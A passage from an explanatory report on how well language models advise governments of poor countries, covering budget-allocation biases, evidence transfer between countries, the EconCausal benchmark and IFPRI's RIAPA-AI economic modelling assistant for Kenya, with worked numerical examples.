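| Environmental harm | −14.5 |
| Income inequality | −14.3 |
| Risk to financial stability | −12.7 |
| Public debt | −9.0 |
| Inflation | −7.1 |
| Economic growth | +2.9 |

Four other models rated the fiscal stimulus policy, and unemployment had the largest effect on the ratings of all four. Chupilkin describes this as a left-of-center orientation. But the exact ranking of the factors depends on how much each one varied. "Higher" growth was only 1.5 percentage points above "lower" growth, while public debt went from below 60 to 90 percent of GDP. A larger difference in growth might have had a larger effect.

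The experiment doesn't specify Country X's income level, so it can't show how models would advise a poor country. If they kept the same weights there, their emphasis on unemployment could mislead policymakers. Many of the self-employed in poor countries can't afford to go without work, so unemployment can be low even when incomes are desperately low. Growth may deserve much more weight there than these models gave it.

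Such leanings can affect a model's factual accuracy as well as its priorities. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports that models were more accurate about economic effects when the true finding favored government intervention. The gap was 20 percentage points in healthcare and 15 in welfare and redistribution, but only 1 in trade. People can reasonably disagree about how much unemployment matters compared with inflation, but these are factual errors. A ministry considering a new welfare program would be less likely to get a correct answer if the research showed that such programs failed.

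### Social budgets for Spain and Germany

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide a national social budget among 12 areas containing 72 spending items. Each model did this six times for Spain and six times for Germany. The prompt gave the size of the budget and described each country's main problems.

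The models gave far less money to pensions and far more to housing than European governments do. The researchers suggest that models follow public debate rather than actual budgets, and that housing and unemployment get more attention in that debate than pensions do. Another possible explanation is that the list of items had seven for housing but only five for pensions, so a model that spread the money evenly across the list would also give housing too much. The last column of the table shows the result of an even split.

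| Area | Real share (%, approximate) | Models' average (%) | Even split across items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 40–45 | 14–15 | 7 |
| Health | 25–30 | 19 | 15 |
| Family | 8–10 | 6 | 8 |
| Employment | 5–6 | 11 | 10 |
| Housing | 1–3 | 8–9 | 10 |

For pensions, health and housing, the models' average falls between the real share and an even split. GPT-4o gave pensions only 8 percent, close to an even split. The format of the question may therefore explain much of the gap. The real budget also isn't necessarily the right one. The prompt mentioned housing shortages in both countries, so it was sensible to give housing some extra money.

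The models adapted only weakly to the country. GPT-4o and DeepSeek produced almost the same budget for Spain and Germany, although the two prompts described quite different problems. Claude changed the most, giving pensions 25.6 percent in Spain and 19.7 percent in Germany, and health 22.4 percent in Spain and 25.7 percent in Germany. Grok gave a little more to migration in Germany, where the prompt mentioned over two million refugees. Real social budgets have a similar structure across Europe, so large changes weren't necessarily called for. The study covered only Spain and Germany, both rich countries, so it can't show whether models would give Mozambique a European budget.

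Claude and DeepSeek were the most alike, with a correlation of 0.99 between their budgets for Spain, although the researchers had expected the main divide to be between Western and Chinese models. Both models concentrated money in a few areas, while GPT-4o spread it more evenly. A ministry that consulted an American and a Chinese model for balance could therefore get nearly the same advice from both.

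### Is rich-country text the cause?

The best evidence for the rich-country explanation is that errors grow as countries get poorer and less connected. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) reports the same pattern in predictions of public opinion on climate action. GDP per person accounted for 11 to 27 percent of the variation in error between countries, depending on the model, so most of the variation had other causes. Part of the pattern may also arise because poorer populations are harder to predict. Powdthavee found that life satisfaction varies more among people with low incomes, which would increase any forecaster's errors.

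Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that models erred in opposite directions for rich and poor countries, which suggests that the models averaged over all populations. This pattern fits less well with the explanation that models apply a rich-country slope everywhere, because they would then have been right about rich countries and wrong only about poor ones.

The two explanations are compatible if the average gives more weight to rich countries. In the earlier illustration, the true slopes were 0.30 in the poor country and 0.10 in the rich one. If four-fifths of the relevant text described rich countries, a model that averaged over the text would use a slope of (0.8 × 0.10) + (0.2 × 0.30) = 0.14, which is 0.04 too steep for the rich country and 0.16 too flat for the poor one. Nobody has measured these weights, so this account is plausible but not established.

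Averaging also explains some of the lost variety within countries. Call a person's true answer Y and the information given to the model X. The single prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average answer among people with the same X, written E[Y|X]. These averages can't vary more than the answers themselves:

Var(E[Y|X]) ≤ Var(Y)

Two farmers of the same age, income and religion may differ greatly in how satisfied they are, but the best single guess is the same for both. Powdthavee found that ordinary regressions also narrowed the spread, so some of the narrowing would happen with any method that makes one prediction per person.

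Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, is a stronger alternative explanation for models' rich-country assumptions. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) had models answer World Values Survey questions as people from 12 countries, then compared the spread of their answers with the real spread. Before post-training, Llama 3.1 70B produced about 1.2 times the real spread, both for five rich Western countries and for the seven others. After the first stage of post-training, the spread fell to 81 percent of the real spread for the Western countries and 43 percent for the others. Later stages changed little. When Ziaei trained a later version on survey answers, it became more accurate overall, but its answers for Nigeria had only 11 percent of the real spread.

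Averaging can't account for a loss that large. Ziaei estimates that an ideal predictor with the same information would have kept about 31 percent of the spread on average, and Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya all fell below that. The gap between Western and other countries also can't have come straight from the original training text, because it was absent before post-training. The original model's answers were closer to the real distributions than those of any other model tested, so random guessing doesn't explain why it showed no gap.

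These results are about variety, however, and the test questions covered values, trust and politics, not economics. They don't show whether post-training also flattened the link between income and satisfaction. The effect of post-training also varies by model, and the Qwen models that Ziaei tested showed little or no gap between Western and other countries.

Models may also rely on stereotypes or loose word associations. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), three leading models gave advice on personal dilemmas that was more individualist than local survey answers, most of all for Nigeria. For Japan, their advice was less individualist than the survey answers, reflecting a traditional image of the country that those answers no longer support. Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave models made-up research linking life satisfaction to absurdities such as hearing unicorn voices.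 Three of the four models extended the supposed effect to similar-sounding statements that the research never mentioned. Such word association could explain why most of the models overrated education, which people often write about as a path to a good life.

Some of the error still comes from missing information. In the same study, telling Claude that life satisfaction tends to be lower in Sub-Saharan Africa considerably improved its predictions for four African countries but didn't fully correct them. Its predictions for Latin America changed too, even though the added sentence didn't mention that region.

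Where a model was built seems to matter less. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compared 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers on a standard map of cultural values. All ten models that they could place, including the Chinese ones, were on the side that emphasizes self-expression over economic and physical security. Shared training text or similar post-training could produce this result.

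The same study found that changing only the tone of the prompt could shift a model's answers by as much as real countries differ from each other. Using identical wording for every country, as the study on charts did, partly avoids this problem. Tone is more likely to distort estimates of a model's general leanings, such as the weight it gives to unemployment, because different wording might have produced different weights.

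## Applying evidence from one country to another

A government considering a new policy rarely has a study of it from its own country, so its advisers have to judge whether results from elsewhere would hold at home. Economists call the extent to which a finding holds in other places and times its external validity. Development economists have argued about external validity for years, and a recent test measures how well language models handle it.

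### A good study from the wrong place

Many economists consider randomized controlled trials the most reliable way to measure what a program does. Researchers use a lottery to decide who gets the program, so people who get it and people who don't are alike on average, and later differences between the two groups come from the program. Comparisons without a lottery can be biased. For example, if ambitious farmers are more likely to take out loans, borrowers will earn more than other farmers even if the loans do nothing.

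A trial measures a policy's effect only where researchers ran it. A ministry may have to choose between a careful trial from abroad and a rough comparison from its own country. In *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters*, Pritchett and Sandefur (2015) compared these options for several common policies, including microcredit (small loans to poor people), migration and education programs. They judged each option by its mean squared error, the average squared gap between the prediction and the true effect. The rough local evidence had a lower error than the trial from elsewhere. Adding trials from more places reduced the local evidence's advantage but didn't necessarily reverse it.

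A simplified calculation shows why. Let V be the variance of a program's true effect across countries, and b the typical bias of a local comparison. If the countries' effects are independent and each study is large enough to ignore chance errors, the expected squared errors are:

Local comparison: b²

Average of trials from n other countries: V(1 + 1/n)

More trials shrink 1/n but not V, because even a perfect estimate of the average effect is wrong for a country that isn't average. Suppose the effect of a cash transfer on household income has a variance of 100 across countries, and the local comparison is typically off by 8 percentage points. The local comparison then has a squared error of 64, while a single foreign trial has an expected squared error of 200, and adding more foreign trials can't reduce that below 100. If the local comparison is off by 12 points instead, its squared error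 is 144, which is higher than the 133 expected from averaging three foreign trials.

Pritchett and Sandefur had already made a more basic objection in *Context Matters for Size* (2013). A comparison without random assignment measures the true effect plus any bias. If such comparisons give very different results in different countries, then the true effect, the bias or both must vary. Anyone who applies one trial's result everywhere is assuming that only the bias varies, and reviews of evidence rarely state or defend this assumption.

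In *Let's Take the Con Out of Randomized Control Trials in Development*, Pritchett (2021) applied the same reasoning to the difference in learning between private and public schools in many developing countries. Relying only on rigorous studies from elsewhere gave prediction errors three times as large as using each country's own biased estimate. That figure depends on assumptions about how large the biases are. Pritchett recommends weighing trials together with everything else known about the country.

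Others think this gives too much credit to rough local evidence. In reply to a similar argument, the Financial Access Initiative, a research center, said that the biases in non-randomized studies can be huge. The formula is consistent with both views, since the foreign trials are the better guide when b is large enough. But a ministry usually can't tell how large its local bias is without running its own trial.

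### How much results vary

The more a program's effects differ between places, the stronger the case for local evidence. Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, found large differences. The study covered 15,024 estimates from 635 papers on 20 types of development program, according to *Generalisability*, a guide to designing trials. Programs run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after adjustment for study size. A ministry that copies a charity's successful program should therefore expect a weaker result, even if the charity worked in the same country.

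An early draft of *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?*, quoted in an online post of the same title, reported that for a typical program and outcome, on average, 37 percent of studies found a significant positive effect, 5 percent a significant negative one and 58 percent no significant effect. After one significant positive result, the next had a 61 percent chance of being insignificant.

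Those odds make programs look less consistent than they are. "Insignificant" means that a study couldn't distinguish the effect from zero, which often happens in small studies even when a program works. Later research on microcredit found that about 60 percent of the variation between trials was due to chance, according to VoxDev's *Understanding the average effect of microcredit*, and the findings seemed to carry over reasonably well to other settings. Pritchett and Sandefur used microcredit as one of their examples, so the case against foreign trials is weaker there than it first appeared.

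Results can also differ within one place. Pritchett, writing for the RISE Programme, an education research program, described an experiment that tested two ways of using computers in schools. One had an effect of +0.32 and the other −0.58, both large for an education program. An adviser who knows only that computers in schools worked somewhere doesn't know enough to recommend them, even for the same town.

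Advisers can better predict a program's effect in a new country if they know why it worked elsewhere. The IGC, a research center on economic growth, gives the example of a program whose effect depends on the local labor market, so an adviser can adjust the prediction up or down for local conditions. Vivalt also found that accounting for the characteristics of studies appreciably reduced the unexplained variation in their results. Pritchett points out that agronomists understand how plants use nutrients, so they can work out the right dose of fertilizer from a soil test instead of averaging past trials. Economists have no theory that reliable, but they can still ask what conditions a program needed to work and whether the new country has them.

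### Looking for what one economy needs

A policy that works well in most countries can be wrong for a country that lacks something the policy depends on. Rodrik (2008), in *Second-Best Institutions*, argued that developing countries should often depart from international best practice and use second-best institutions, which are designed around market and government failures that a country can't remove soon. His examples came from contract enforcement, entrepreneurship, trade and macroeconomic stability.

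A reform that brings a country's contract enforcement closer to best practice could reduce trade. Where courts are slow, traders often deal only with people they know, and anyone who cheats loses future business. Slightly better courts can weaken this threat by making it easier for a cheat to find new partners, but still be too slow to deter cheating themselves.

For the fuel subsidy, a second-best policy for a state that can't identify its poor households might be to pay everyone the same smaller amount, or to keep diesel cheap for buses and food trucks. Both options waste some money on people who don't need it, but they can protect families that a targeted program would miss. A language model may be less likely to suggest them because international reports devote much more space to best practice than to local compromises.

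In *Institutions for High-Quality Growth*, Rodrik argued that countries need local knowledge and experiments to find institutions that suit them. But a finance ministry can't test everything at once, so it also needs a way to decide what to try first.

Ricardo Hausmann, Dani Rodrik and Andrés Velasco developed a procedure for this in the 2000s, called growth diagnostics. It looks for the binding constraint, the obstacle whose removal would do most for growth. The first step is to ask whether private investment is low because investors expect poor returns or because finance is too expensive. In their simple model, the growth rate g is:

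g = σ[r(1 − τ) − ρ]

Here r is the return on an investment before losses, and τ is the share of that return that investors expect to lose to taxes, corruption or other causes. ρ is the cost of finance, and σ measures how willing people are to postpone spending when returns are higher.

Two countries can have the same growth rate for different reasons. In a hypothetical example, r is 20 percent and σ is 0.5 in both countries. In country A, investors expect to lose half their returns and finance costs 8 percent. In country B, they expect to lose only a tenth, but finance costs 16 percent.

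| | Growth now (%) | After halving losses (%) | After halving the cost of finance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Country B | 1.0 | 1.5 | 5.0 |

Country A should start with investors' losses and country B with finance. A list of best practices would include both reforms for both countries without ranking them by importance.

The next steps divide each answer further. Poor returns, for example, could come from bad roads, a lack of skilled workers or weak property rights. Economists look for signs of scarcity at each step. If the main constraint is a lack of skills, skilled workers should earn unusually high wages. If the main constraint is electricity, many firms will have bought generators. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco concluded that the main constraint was expensive finance in Brazil and a lack of profitable investments in El Salvador.

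A language model can easily list these questions, but answering them requires local figures on interest rates, wages and power cuts. In a data-poor economy, many of those figures are missing or cover only formal firms. The diagnosis also requires judgment, because several constraints can bind at once and some reforms are politically impossible.

### The EconCausal test

In *EconCausal*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can predict how an economic effect changes with its setting. They used working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organization, that later appeared in five leading economics journals or three leading finance journals. GPT-5 mini extracted the causal findings, and three other models checked them. This produced 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers.

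Each finding consists of a cause, an outcome, a description of the setting in up to 100 words, and one of four results: an increase, a decrease, no significant effect, or mixed effects. Three economists reviewed a sample of 206 findings and approved 87 percent of those that had passed the automated checks.

The researchers gave 19 models three tasks. In the first, a model receives the setting, the cause and the outcome, and predicts the result. The second adds a comparable finding from another setting. The third is the same as the second, except that the researchers falsify the added finding's result.

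One example is about insurance subsidies. In an experiment with about 3,500 rice-farming households in Jiangxi province, China, higher subsidies led more farmers to buy a new crop insurance that paid out according to the weather. The model must predict whether higher subsidies also increased enrollment in CommCare, a subsidized health insurance program in Massachusetts.

A good answer starts with why the subsidy worked in Jiangxi. It lowered the price farmers paid, and people generally buy more when prices fall. The model should then check whether anything in Massachusetts would prevent this. The state already required most adults to have health insurance, but many eligible people still went without, so a lower price could lead more of them to buy it. The model should therefore predict an increase. In the third task, the model is given the result that subsidies *reduced* purchases in Jiangxi.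 It should still predict an increase for Massachusetts, because the reasoning about prices doesn't depend on the Chinese result.

### When the earlier finding misleads

In this example, the effect was the same in both places. The second task had 415 such pairs, and the result differed between the two settings in 124 of them. The table shows accuracy for some of the models, rounded to whole percentages. Its last row, calculated from the number of pairs, shows the score a model would get by always repeating the earlier result.

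| Model | All pairs | Pairs with different results | Earlier result falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91 | 81 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79 | 66 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77 | 48 | 66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 40 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 34 | 40 |
| Average of all 19 | 75 | 44 | 59 |
| Repeating the earlier result | 70 | 0 | 10 |

Models averaged 74.75 percent accuracy on all pairs, less than 5 points better than simply repeating the earlier finding. They were right about 88 percent of the time when the two settings had the same result, but only 44.27 percent of the time when the results differed. Seeing the earlier finding lowered their accuracy on the pairs with different results by 11.54 points. This is close to the problem that Pritchett and Sandefur described, because a sound result from one setting made predictions about another worse.

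The studies found opposite effects in only 50 of the 124 "different" pairs. In the others, at least one study found no significant effect or mixed effects. The low score therefore reflects both failures to notice that an effect has reversed and failures to recognize when there is no clear effect.

False findings influenced the models too. The researchers showed each model three versions of every pair, which differed only in the false result attached to the earlier study. The model changed its prediction at least once in 49 percent of cases.

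A correct prediction can also come with a bad explanation. In one example, the researchers told GPT-5.2 that an earlier American study had found that government spending reduced output, when the study had found an increase. The model correctly predicted an increase in the second study, but it attributed the supposed decrease in the first to the monetary and fiscal policies of the time. An official who read this answer would get sound advice about spending and a plausible explanation for a result the earlier study never found.

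Raising the word limit for descriptions of the setting from 100 to 300 increased average accuracy on the second task by only 0.66 points.

### How much better the best models are

The averages include some very small models, and stronger models have since replaced all the leading ones in the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 80.6 percent of the pairs with different results, compared with 33.9 percent for GPT-4o, so the weakness is not inherent to language models. A ministry using a current leading model should see fewer of these errors than the test average.

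Part of Gemini's lead could come from remembering the papers. When the researchers gave it 68 of the settings without any titles or names, it correctly identified the title, an author and the journal for 78 percent of them, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4o. Gemini was no more accurate on the papers it recognized, which suggests that recognizing a paper doesn't produce the right answers, though a model could remember a result without being able to name its source. On 101 other pairs, whose second paper came out after August 2025, Gemini's accuracy was 82 percent, down from 91 percent on the first set, while Claude Opus 4.6's was 84 percent, up from 79 percent. The two sets differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't settle how much memory contributes. Memory's contribution matters for data-poor economies because there is often no published study of them for a model to remember.

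Human experts also found the test hard. Three economists, two of whom worked on the study, each answered ten questions per task. On pairs with different results, they were right 47 percent of the time, while the commercial models averaged 36 percent on the same questions. When the earlier result was false, the economists did worse than those models, with 23 percent against 50. Thirty answers per task are too few to rank people against models, but they show that a model with a low score isn't necessarily worse than the human adviser it might replace. The economists also worked from the same short descriptions as the models, whereas a real adviser could look up the evidence and call someone who knows the country.

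### Programs that don't work

Models were especially bad at recognizing when a policy had no significant effect. They identified only 19.16 percent of such results on average across the three tasks, with economics and finance counted separately in the first. In that first task, they identified about 80 percent of increases and 65 percent of decreases.

The models' difficulty identifying insignificant results matters more for development advice than their overall scores suggest, because most findings in the journals were increases or decreases. In Vivalt's early draft, 58 percent of results for a typical development program were insignificant. If a model had the average success rates from the economics questions and faced 100 results in the draft's proportions, it would correctly identify about 30 of the 37 increases, 3 of the 5 decreases and 10 of the 58 insignificant results. Its accuracy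 would be about 43 percent, compared with 69 percent on the economics questions.

The model would also attribute benefits or harms to many programs for which studies detected no effect. A ministry that asks whether to keep funding a training program could get the answer that such programs raise earnings, when the best available study found no evidence that they do. The ministry would then keep funding the program instead of something with better evidence. This mistake is harder to notice than a wrong inflation rate, because there is nearly always a plausible reason why training should raise earnings.

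A model could also make the opposite error and treat an insignificant result as proof that a program failed. A useful adviser would distinguish a large study that found almost no effect from one too small to show whether the program worked. EconCausal gives both the same label, so it can't test whether models can distinguish them.

This may be partly because journals prefer clear results, which would leave models with few examples of policies that made no difference. GPT-4o was also overconfident. Its stated probabilities were fairly accurate for increases and decreases, but for finance findings of no effect, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 84 percentage points. Lee and colleagues ran this check only on GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

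### From published findings to advice

EconCausal doesn't report how many of its papers are about poor countries, but the share is probably small. The World Bank's *The Challenges to Creating Country-Specific Policy* uses data that end around 2004 and counts 2,383 papers on the United States in the five leading economics journals, compared with 65 on China, 39 on India and 34 on all of Sub-Saharan Africa. Development research has since taken up more of these journals, according to *Network analysis of “top-five” economics journals* (Galofré-Vilà, 2026), which covers 2000 to 2024.

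About 12 percent of the questions in EconCausal's first task have the subject code for economic development, innovation and growth, which also covers research on technology in rich countries. Models answered 68 percent of these correctly, about the same share as for the other questions. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show how well they would predict effects in Chad or Mozambique. Many of the paired studies in the second task may come from the same country, as in the government spending example, where both used American data.

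Giving advice also involves much more than predicting the direction of a published result. In the insurance example, a finance ministry would already expect a subsidy to increase purchases, but it would need to know how many more farmers would buy insurance for each dollar spent, whether they would keep it after the subsidy ended, and whether the same money would do more good elsewhere. It would also have to consider effects on the wider economy, which a study of a few thousand households can miss.

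The test is easier than real advising in one respect, because the researchers supply an accurate description of the setting. An official has to write that description, and may not know how strictly the government enforces a law or how many firms ignore it. A careful adviser would then ask for more information. When the researchers removed the descriptions and let GPT-4o answer "unknown", it gave that answer for only 7 percent of the economics questions and 9 percent of the finance questions. For the rest, it predicted an effect without being told which country the question was about.

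## Tracing a shock through a whole economy

A policy's effects usually spread beyond the market where they start. If a government cuts its fuel subsidy, businesses pay more as well as drivers. In Kenya, businesses use 76 percent of all oil products, according to a 2022 brief by Breisinger, Diao and colleagues, *Kenya*, which covers the price shocks that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Much of that fuel goes into transport, so other prices rise too. Families then have less to spend on other things, so the people who sell those things earn less, and some lay off workers. A ministry that looked only at what households spend on petrol would miss most of these effects.

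Economists use general equilibrium models to follow all these effects at once. Computable general equilibrium (CGE) models start from a picture of the economy in one year, with supply equal to demand in every market. The user then makes a change, such as raising the tax on fuel. At the old prices, some markets no longer balance, because transport firms want less diesel and shoppers can afford fewer goods. Software searches for a new set of prices at which every market balances again and everyone's spending matches their income. The difference between this new solution and the starting picture is the estimated effect of the change.

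The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), a research organization that works mainly on poor countries, has built such models for many governments. Its model is called RIAPA (Rural Investment and Policy Analysis). The Kenyan version has 46 industries, eight types of labor, capital and land, and ten groups of households, split into the same five income bands in the countryside and in towns.

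### What the model needs to know about a country

The main input is a social accounting matrix, a table of who paid whom in a given year. Each row shows what one group received and each column shows what it paid. This invented example has only three groups:

| Received by | From farms | From other firms | From households | Total received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farms | 0 | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Other firms | 20 | 0 | 130 | 150 |
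| Households | 80 | 120 | 0 | 200 |
| Total paid | 100 | 150 | 200 | |

Every group's total payments must equal its total receipts. If food sales to households fall from 70 to 60, farms have 10 less to spend on wages and supplies, and the table shows who normally gets that money. A real matrix draws on national accounts, household surveys and tax records, so the gaps and outdated base years described earlier affect it too.

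The matrix describes one year but not how people respond to change. For that, the model needs elasticities, which measure how much one thing changes when another does. Breisinger and colleagues assumed that a 1 percent rise in the price of fertilizer reduces its use by 0.15 percent. Kenyan farmers use fertilizer on 71 percent of their maize land, and the researchers assumed that farmers who don't use it are about 20 percent less productive. If the price doubles, maize productivity falls by:

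100% × 0.15 × 0.71 × 0.20 = 2.1%

With an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.15, the loss would be 7.1 percent. Researchers often have to borrow an elasticity from another country or choose a plausible value. A user who sees only the final report may not notice how much the estimated loss depends on that choice.

The economist also has to choose closure rules, which determine what stays fixed and what adjusts. Suppose the government cuts the fuel subsidy. Under one rule, tax rates stay the same and the government's savings rise, which can pay for investment. Under another, the government's savings stay the same and taxes on household incomes fall, which does little for people too poor to pay them. The economist also chooses whether the model keeps everyone employed and lets wages fall, or keeps wages fixed and lets people lose their jobs. Two economists with identical data can therefore disagree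 about who gains from the same reform.

### How RIAPA-AI works

Running such a model takes specialized software and years of training, which few ministries in poor countries have. In 2026 IFPRI introduced RIAPA-AI, which lets users run RIAPA by typing questions into a chat window. *An Agentic AI Assistant for Country-Level Economic Modeling* (Mukashov, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the three steps the assistant takes to answer a question.

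First, a language model turns the question into changes to RIAPA's inputs. A 20 percent rise in world energy prices, for example, becomes a 20 percent increase in the import price of each energy product. The user can discuss the details and must confirm the scenario. Second, a cloud server solves the equations, which the language model can't alter. Third, the language model compares the results with the starting point and writes a report of 10 to 12 pages on output, prices, household incomes, poverty and hunger. Its instructions are to base everything it writes on those results.

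The whole process takes about two minutes. Solving the equations costs 2.5 cents, and the language model and other cloud services cost up to 85 cents more, depending on how many follow-up questions the user asks. The server also has an annual fee, which covers any number of users. A standard desktop license for the modeling software costs thousands of dollars per computer. Users can download the scenario, code and results to check them on their own machines. For now, people have to ask IFPRI for access, and the pilot covers only Kenya, though the plan is to cover 40 countries.

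In May 2026, the Kenya Institute for Public Policy Research and Analysis held a two-day workshop with IFPRI in Nairobi, where Kenyan policy researchers ran simulations on the new tool (Mbuthia 2026, *KIPPRA and CGIAR Policy Innovations enhance policy modelling skills*). IFPRI published its evaluation shortly afterwards. There is no public record yet of a government decision based on a RIAPA-AI report.

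### The test against a plain model and human experts

Mukashov and colleagues wrote 80 scenarios for Kenya, most of which raised or lowered a single input by 10 or 20 percent. The scenarios covered productivity and the supply of labor, land and capital; trade and the wider economy; and taxes and subsidies. The team tested RIAPA-AI and Gemini 3 Pro, an ordinary language model, on these scenarios. Eight IFPRI modelers, who averaged more than ten years' experience, each worked through ten scenarios using the desktop version of RIAPA.

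Three senior economists graded the answers and had to agree on every score. An answer got 1 if it was sound and thorough enough to use for policy, 0.5 if it got the general direction right but missed important effects, and 0 if it was wrong, misleading or made up. They graded correctness, depth (whether the answer traced the shock to winners and losers) and objectivity (whether it kept to the evidence). The table shows the share of answers that scored 1 ("policy ready" in the study).

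| | Correctness (%) | Depth (%) | Objectivity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIAPA-AI | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Human modelers | 93.3 | 92.9 | 100 |
| Plain model | 60.5 | 38.2 | 59.2 |

The gap between RIAPA-AI and the plain model is far too large to be due to chance, but the gap between RIAPA-AI and the humans could be. The panel graded the humans' correctness on only 60 scenarios, and the humans fell short on four because they left out secondary details. One modeler, for example, forgot to include petroleum in a global energy shock. If RIAPA-AI and the humans were equally good, the chance that all four differences would favor the same side would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5 percent.

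The study also reports that the humans' errors were significantly more severe, with a 4.6 percent probability that the difference arose by chance. But that figure matches an approximation meant for larger samples, and an exact calculation for four equal differences again gives 12.5 percent. Sixty scenarios are also too few to rule out a modest gap in accuracy in either direction, so the lack of a clear difference does not prove the study's conclusion that the two are equally accurate.

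The human errors are also weak evidence of how economists perform in normal work. The modelers had ten simulations to do and spent up to 75 minutes on each, and Mukashov and colleagues attribute the omissions to fatigue. Economists preparing advice for a government would usually spend days or weeks on one scenario. RIAPA-AI's clearest advantage is therefore speed.

### Where the plain model did well and badly

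The plain model did best on trade and the wider economy. Textbooks often explain that a weaker currency helps exporters and that higher world prices make imports more expensive, so a model trained on text has many examples to follow. Even on these topics, its answers were shallower than RIAPA-AI's because it couldn't determine which Kenyan households would gain or lose.

The model did much worse on productivity. It predicted that rural incomes would rise when farms became more productive. But people don't eat much more when food is plentiful, so a bigger harvest can push prices down a long way. If the harvest grows by 20 percent and the price falls by 25 percent, farmers earn 10 percent less than before (1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9).

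Taxes were the other weak area. The plain model often described how a tax change would affect families' spending money but left out what would happen to the government's budget. A tax cut costs the government revenue, so it has to spend less, borrow more or raise another tax, and each of these affects someone.

In these mistakes, the plain model usually got the first effect right but missed that the next effect would partly reverse it. It either stopped at the first effect or continued in the same direction. A CGE model can't stop at the first effect because its equations have to balance.

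### Who suffers in a drought

One scenario cut the productivity of Kenya's cereal farms by 20 percent, roughly what a severe drought might do. The plain model estimated that GDP would shrink by 1 to 2 percent, not far from RIAPA-AI's 0.83 percent. But it predicted that rural households would suffer most, whereas RIAPA-AI found that the urban poor would, because the smaller harvest made food more expensive. According to the study, rural Kenyan households sell more crops than they buy, so higher prices made up for part of their losses.

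If, for example, the harvest is 20 percent smaller and the price is 25 percent higher, the crop is worth as much as before, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Farmers' total earnings haven't changed, but people who buy their food pay 25 percent more for it.

That calculation treats farmers only as sellers, but they also eat maize. The next table, whose numbers are also invented, has three households that each eat ten bags of maize a year, even when a drought cuts every harvest by 20 percent. A bag costs $40 in a normal year. The last three columns show how much better or worse off each household is after feeding itself, depending on how far the price rises.

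| Household | Normal harvest (bags) | Price up 10% | Price up 25% | Price up 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large farm | 100 | −$520 | −$100 | +$600 |
| Small farm | 8 | −$78 | −$100 | −$136 |
| Urban family | 0 | −$40 | −$100 | −$200 |

The small farm is a net buyer of food, which means it buys more than it sells. In a normal year it buys two bags for $80. After the drought it harvests only 6.4 bags and has to buy 3.6, which cost $180 if the price has risen by 25 percent. The large farm is a net seller and profits from the drought if the price rises by 50 percent.

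With a 25 percent price rise, all three households lose the same amount, because the ten bags they eat are each worth $10 more. The urban family loses the most only if the price rises by more than 25 percent. If it rises by 10 percent, the farms lose more and the plain model's prediction is right. Who loses the most therefore depends on how sharply prices rise, which depends on how willing people are to switch to other foods and how easily traders can import more grain. The paper doesn't give the size of the food price rise in its drought scenario.

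Kenya normally imports only 2 percent of its maize, but traders bring in more from Uganda and Tanzania after a bad harvest, so prices may rise less than that figure suggests. *A Farm Gate-to-Consumer Value Chain Analysis of Kenya's Maize Marketing System* (Kirimi, Sitko and colleagues, 2011) found that the only border charge on this regional trade was a 2.75 percent inspection fee. If the region couldn't supply enough, importers turned to the world market and lobbied the government to waive its 50 percent duty. The government's decision on that duty could therefore change who suffers most from a bad harvest.

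### How many Kenyan farmers are net buyers

Kirimi and colleagues found that most rural farm households bought more maize, the country's main food, than they sold. The claim that rural households are net sellers may therefore be true of their crops in total, but not of most families' maize. Two percent of small farms supplied half of the maize that small farms sold, so a rural average can show a surplus even though most rural families lose when maize prices rise. The survey data are from 1997 to 2007, but the researchers expected the problem to grow as farms got smaller.

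Later research also suggests that expensive food hurts many people in the countryside. Martin and Minot, in *Poverty Impacts of Food Price Increases in Kenya*, found that maize accounted for an average of 3.8 percent of household income and 7.2 percent of household spending. Given this gap of 3.4 points, a 10 percent rise in the price of maize would reduce the average household's real income by about 0.34 percent. They estimated that changes in grain prices between February 2020 and July 2022 raised rural poverty from 41.2 to 42.5 percent and urban poverty from 13.4 to 13.9 percent. These estimates cover only the effect of prices, and in a drought farmers would also lose part of their harvest.

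*The Effects of a Large Discrete Maize Price Increase* (2012) found about as many winners as losers among rural households. The winners were mostly in the main maize-growing areas, and the losers were in places where most families were net buyers. RIAPA's ten household groups separate rich from poor and town from country, but a poor family with maize to sell can be in the same group as one that has to buy it.

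RIAPA has also produced a different result for a similar shock. When Breisinger and colleagues used it to study expensive fertilizer, which reduces harvests and raises farmers' costs, poverty rose by 1.8 percentage points in rural areas and only 0.3 points in urban ones. That shock affected many crops, not just cereals, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show that the urban poor don't always suffer most from bad harvests in Kenya. However, CGIAR's *From Income and Food Price Shocks to Food [In]security in Kenya*, which used a different simulation, found that food poverty rose more in urban than in rural areas.

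The disagreement is partly about what "suffer most" means. Urban families may lose a larger share of their income while more rural families fall below the poverty line, because many more of them were already close to it. A ministry deciding where to send food aid would need both figures. The plain model's answer wrongly left out the effect of higher prices on farmers' incomes, but its conclusion that rural households would be hit hardest is more defensible than its grade suggests.

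### Problems with the evaluation

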